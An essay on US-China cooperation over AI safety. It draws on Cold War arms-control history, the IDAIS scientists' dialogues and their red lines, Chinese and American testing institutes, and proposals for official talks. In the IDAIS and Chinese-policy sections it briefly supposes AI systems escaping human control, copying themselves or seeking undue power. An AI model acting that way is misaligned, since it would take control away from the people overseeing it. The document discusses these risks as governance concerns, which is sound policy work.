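In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler attributes the change largely to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and what to do about it. American strategists and scientists developed the theory of arms control around 1960. Kennedy's officials adopted parts of it, and members of the network explained the theory to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and elsewhere. Matthew Evangelista extends the argument to the Soviet government in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He finds that few Soviet scientists could reach the leadership, but one who did could have a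 large effect because the centralised system gave opponents little chance to block what the leaders had accepted.

The scientists may have succeeded only because the leaders already wanted limits. By 1969 the Soviet Union was close to matching the number of American missiles, and its missile defence around Moscow worked poorly. That August the US Senate voted by a margin of one to continue an American missile defence system, so the Soviet Union faced a race in defences that it might well lose. Soviet experts could also work out the argument for limits on their own. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and did not attend Pugwash, urged his government in July 1967 to accept the American proposal.

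An earlier episode supports the objection more directly. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested monitoring a nuclear test ban with sealed, unmanned seismic stations. By December Khrushchev had offered to accept three such stations on Soviet soil and two or three inspections a year. The scientists had therefore helped change an official position within months. But the United States wanted more inspections, neither leader would concede enough to reach agreement, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

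Leaders decided whether there would be a deal, but the experts may have influenced what it covered. If the Soviet government had only wanted limits, it could have asked for fewer missiles on both sides and kept its defences, as Kosygin seemed to prefer in 1967. But by the end of 1970, Soviet negotiators were proposing a treaty on defences alone. Fear of the American missile defence system would explain this change about as well as the influence of Pugwash does. Both explanations could be true, since the scientists had given Soviet leaders a respectable reason to change their position once it was convenient to do so.

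### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent to Pugwash for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University co-founded it in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings.

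| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 2024 | Emergency preparedness and research on independent verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

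The spending figure comes from the excerpts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). At that first meeting the scientists also warned that AI systems might escape human control, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* was more specific, stating that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", seek undue power, or substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice the scientists proposed research into how states might verify each other's claims, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). This research would address the problem that has kept hard bargaining over AI from starting. In London they predicted that within a year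 people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities of states, a forecast that can be checked in 2027.

IDAIS has more of the features of a sustained relation than the official talks do, since it has the same founders, a regular organiser and subjects that recur across meetings. However, scientists who already worry about extreme risks are the most likely to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other experts in either country think.

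The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua centre, and Xiao is her deputy. The talks include former officials, who know what a ministry can accept. The dialogue produced a glossary of AI terms, which is useful preparation for officials who do not share a vocabulary. The glossary did not prevent the delegations in Geneva in May 2024 from disagreeing about which subjects mattered.

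### Has any official position changed?

China's official language on loss of control has changed since Geneva, where its delegation dismissed the subject as academic. In September 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Asia Society reports that this version explicitly covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026 Xi himself called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements compiled by MIRI, an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

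Experts had opportunities to encourage official cooperation. Scientists at the Beijing dialogue presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about the dangers of AI, met Chinese officials privately during a conference in July 2025. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned at the same conference that self-improving systems might escape control.

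The opportunity to influence Beijing does not prove that the expert dialogues did so, and some of the dates are evidence against it. In 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting, China's science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body behind them, and Xi used nearly the same words in 2026. The idea may have reached the leadership through Chinese advisers well before the joint statements. Foreign colleagues could have influenced those advisers earlier, but Singer et al. trace worries about catastrophic risk among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. Models also became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, and that alone could have alarmed Beijing.

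The change in language has had less effect on rules. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that China's engagement abroad had not yet led to substantive safety policy at home, especially rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. They suspected that a recent speech by Xi reflected the advice of experts with international connections, but thought the government backed those experts mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

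There is no public sign that a joint statement or a Chinese expert changed an American position. Washington set up its process for early access to frontier models in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and that announcement explains the timing better than any conference does. Scientists and officials did appear to agree on one concern, but both were probably reacting to Mythos, which had appeared on 7 April. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) dates the London meeting to 17–19 April. The scientists' main concern there was keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and in May Bessent said that the two governments would work on this.

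Contact among experts may also have led to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, because private experts had discussed the subject before the presidents did. But when a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed China's mind, he did not mention the experts.

### CAISI and CnAISDA

The clearest product of expert contact is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China attended. According to Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, well-connected Chinese experts then sought a Chinese counterpart. Chinese panellists became more receptive to the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, after the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and CnAISDA made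 its debut in Paris in February 2025.

CnAISDA is a poor counterpart to CAISI, the American government's testing centre. It is a network of existing institutions, its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its main function is to represent China abroad. Its leaders say it has the government's support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear. An American official who wanted to compare test results would have to approach a member institution such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Another member that tests models, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025.

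Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the Treasury and two security agencies lead the process for early access to models under the executive order of June 2026, while CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. They add that it is unclear whether this process will connect with CAISI's own testing. CAISI also publishes assessments of Chinese models, which makes it an awkward partner for their developers. Asia Society finds that American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's safety experts, even at meetings both attended.

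Asia Society hopes the official dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members and give them more authority. Pairing CAISI with CAICT for particular tests would be quicker, and CAICT seems willing. In July 2026 it invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Its staff also contributed, alongside people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Neutral hosts like Singapore may become more important, since Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly and that some fear such meetings could cause them trouble with later travel.

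### Where the two countries' documents agree

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages to find promising subjects for talks. It leaves out international declarations because the researchers wanted to know what each side tells its own public and companies. They marked all 430 passages that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI. Two researchers independently graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion.

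| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of openness to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting interested groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, opaque models, failure in unusual conditions | Testing models, outside audits, licensing, labelling AI-made content |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability, disclosure, risk assessments, limits on data and computing power |

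The strongest agreement is on ordinary product quality. On the dangers most likely to cause a crisis, the documents use similar words for different things. For example, a CAICT benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same broad category as gambling and pornography, an approach that tests whether a model produces forbidden text. The American concern was whether a model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. Two governments could therefore each report that a model had passed its chemical test without either learning what it wanted to know.

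The study has similar numbers of American and Chinese passages, but their sources differ. Federal agencies and the White House produced 161 of the 189 American passages, while companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese ones. The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies with President Biden's administration, whose main order on AI Trump has since revoked. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before China's safety framework existed, so today's overlap on loss of control is probably greater. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the subjects two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

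They recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models away from non-state actors, and that governments leave commercial product safety to standards bodies.

### Which safety work helps a rival

Research can be risky to share even when rival states agree on the subject. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, makes models less likely to do harm but also more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas of research for four dangers. Joint work could advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give a partner an opening for sabotage. The table shows an example from each area.

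| Area | Possible joint work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A government favours its own companies in the standard |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable models |
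| Evaluation | Testing whether models can help with cyberattacks | Techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities also improve the rival's models |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A verification method can be limited to confirming a claim both sides already know, and protocols mostly record common knowledge. Evaluation is harder because, to test a model well, evaluators must try to make it behave as dangerously as it can. One early technique for this was to tell a model to think step by step, and developers later built that instruction into their products.

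These are informed judgements about categories, not measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not assess how much good each kind of cooperation would do. A rough calculation shows why the benefit matters. McGuire puts the American lead at eight months. Suppose that sharing a method would lower the yearly chance of a Chinese accident that harms Americans by two percentage points, and that Washington considers such an accident as bad as losing its whole lead. Sharing the method is then worth 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 months of lead a year, or about five days, and Washington should keep it secret if it would speed up Chinese developers by more than that. If the accident were ten times as bad as losing the lead, the limit would be about seven weeks. The figures other than McGuire's are invented, but the calculation suggests that the case for sharing a method that also improves models depends on expecting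 very serious accidents. Agreeing on a form for reporting incidents speeds up nobody, so it would be worthwhile on almost any assumption.

### Three purposes for the official dialogue

In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander propose an exchange without bargaining between the two governments, which follows Sheehan's idea of "parallel" discussions and actions. The governments would not aim even for shared norms, though understandings might emerge, as they did on nuclear weapons. The commentary's list of subjects starts with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and dangerous failures of reliability.

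This proposal is the most modest politically, but it carries a high risk of helping a rival. Specialists who compare tests for cyberattacks and weapons are working in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider more sensitive, and methods that make models follow their users' intentions also make them better products. Without a bargain, the side that is ahead gets little in return for what it shares. Each side can protect itself by withholding information, but the exchange could then shrink to material that both have already published. Starting with reliability would be safer than starting with weapons.

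Triolo wants the governments to define red lines and set up a crisis mechanism for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties. How much a government would have to reveal about its models depends on what a red line prohibits. A ban on using AI to attack hospitals concerns conduct, and a government can accept it without explaining what its models can do. The IDAIS red lines mostly concern capability, and enforcing one requires testing whether a model has crossed it. The US government is keeping its own threshold for dangerous cyber abilities classified because the details could reveal how it attacks and defends networks, so it is very unlikely to share them with Beijing. Lines on conduct are therefore easier to agree on, but states can break them in secret. The 2015 cyber agreement set such a line, and its effect is still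 disputed even though companies could count the intrusions.

McGuire wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Limiting both sides would reduce the harm from sharing safety methods, since a rival could do less with what it learned, but it would also require the most trust. If the governments agreed to hold back any model that failed a safety test, each would want to know how the other's test worked, which would require the most sensitive kind of sharing. A limit on computing power would avoid this, because inspectors could check it without learning what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so the limit would need regular revision. Beijing also has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it eight months behind.

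MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might become possible once confidence has grown, so they disagree with Triolo partly about timing. The official dialogue already combines elements of both proposals, since Bessent has promised an exchange on testing models as well as an incident channel. Neither government has proposed the mutual limits McGuire has in mind.

Joint research on verification could begin before the governments settle which purpose they prefer, and there is a precedent. In 1986, American scientists from a private environmental group set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, with Gorbachev's permission. Two years later, the governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. The two sides were learning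 to check the limit set by a 1974 treaty, which came into force in 1990.
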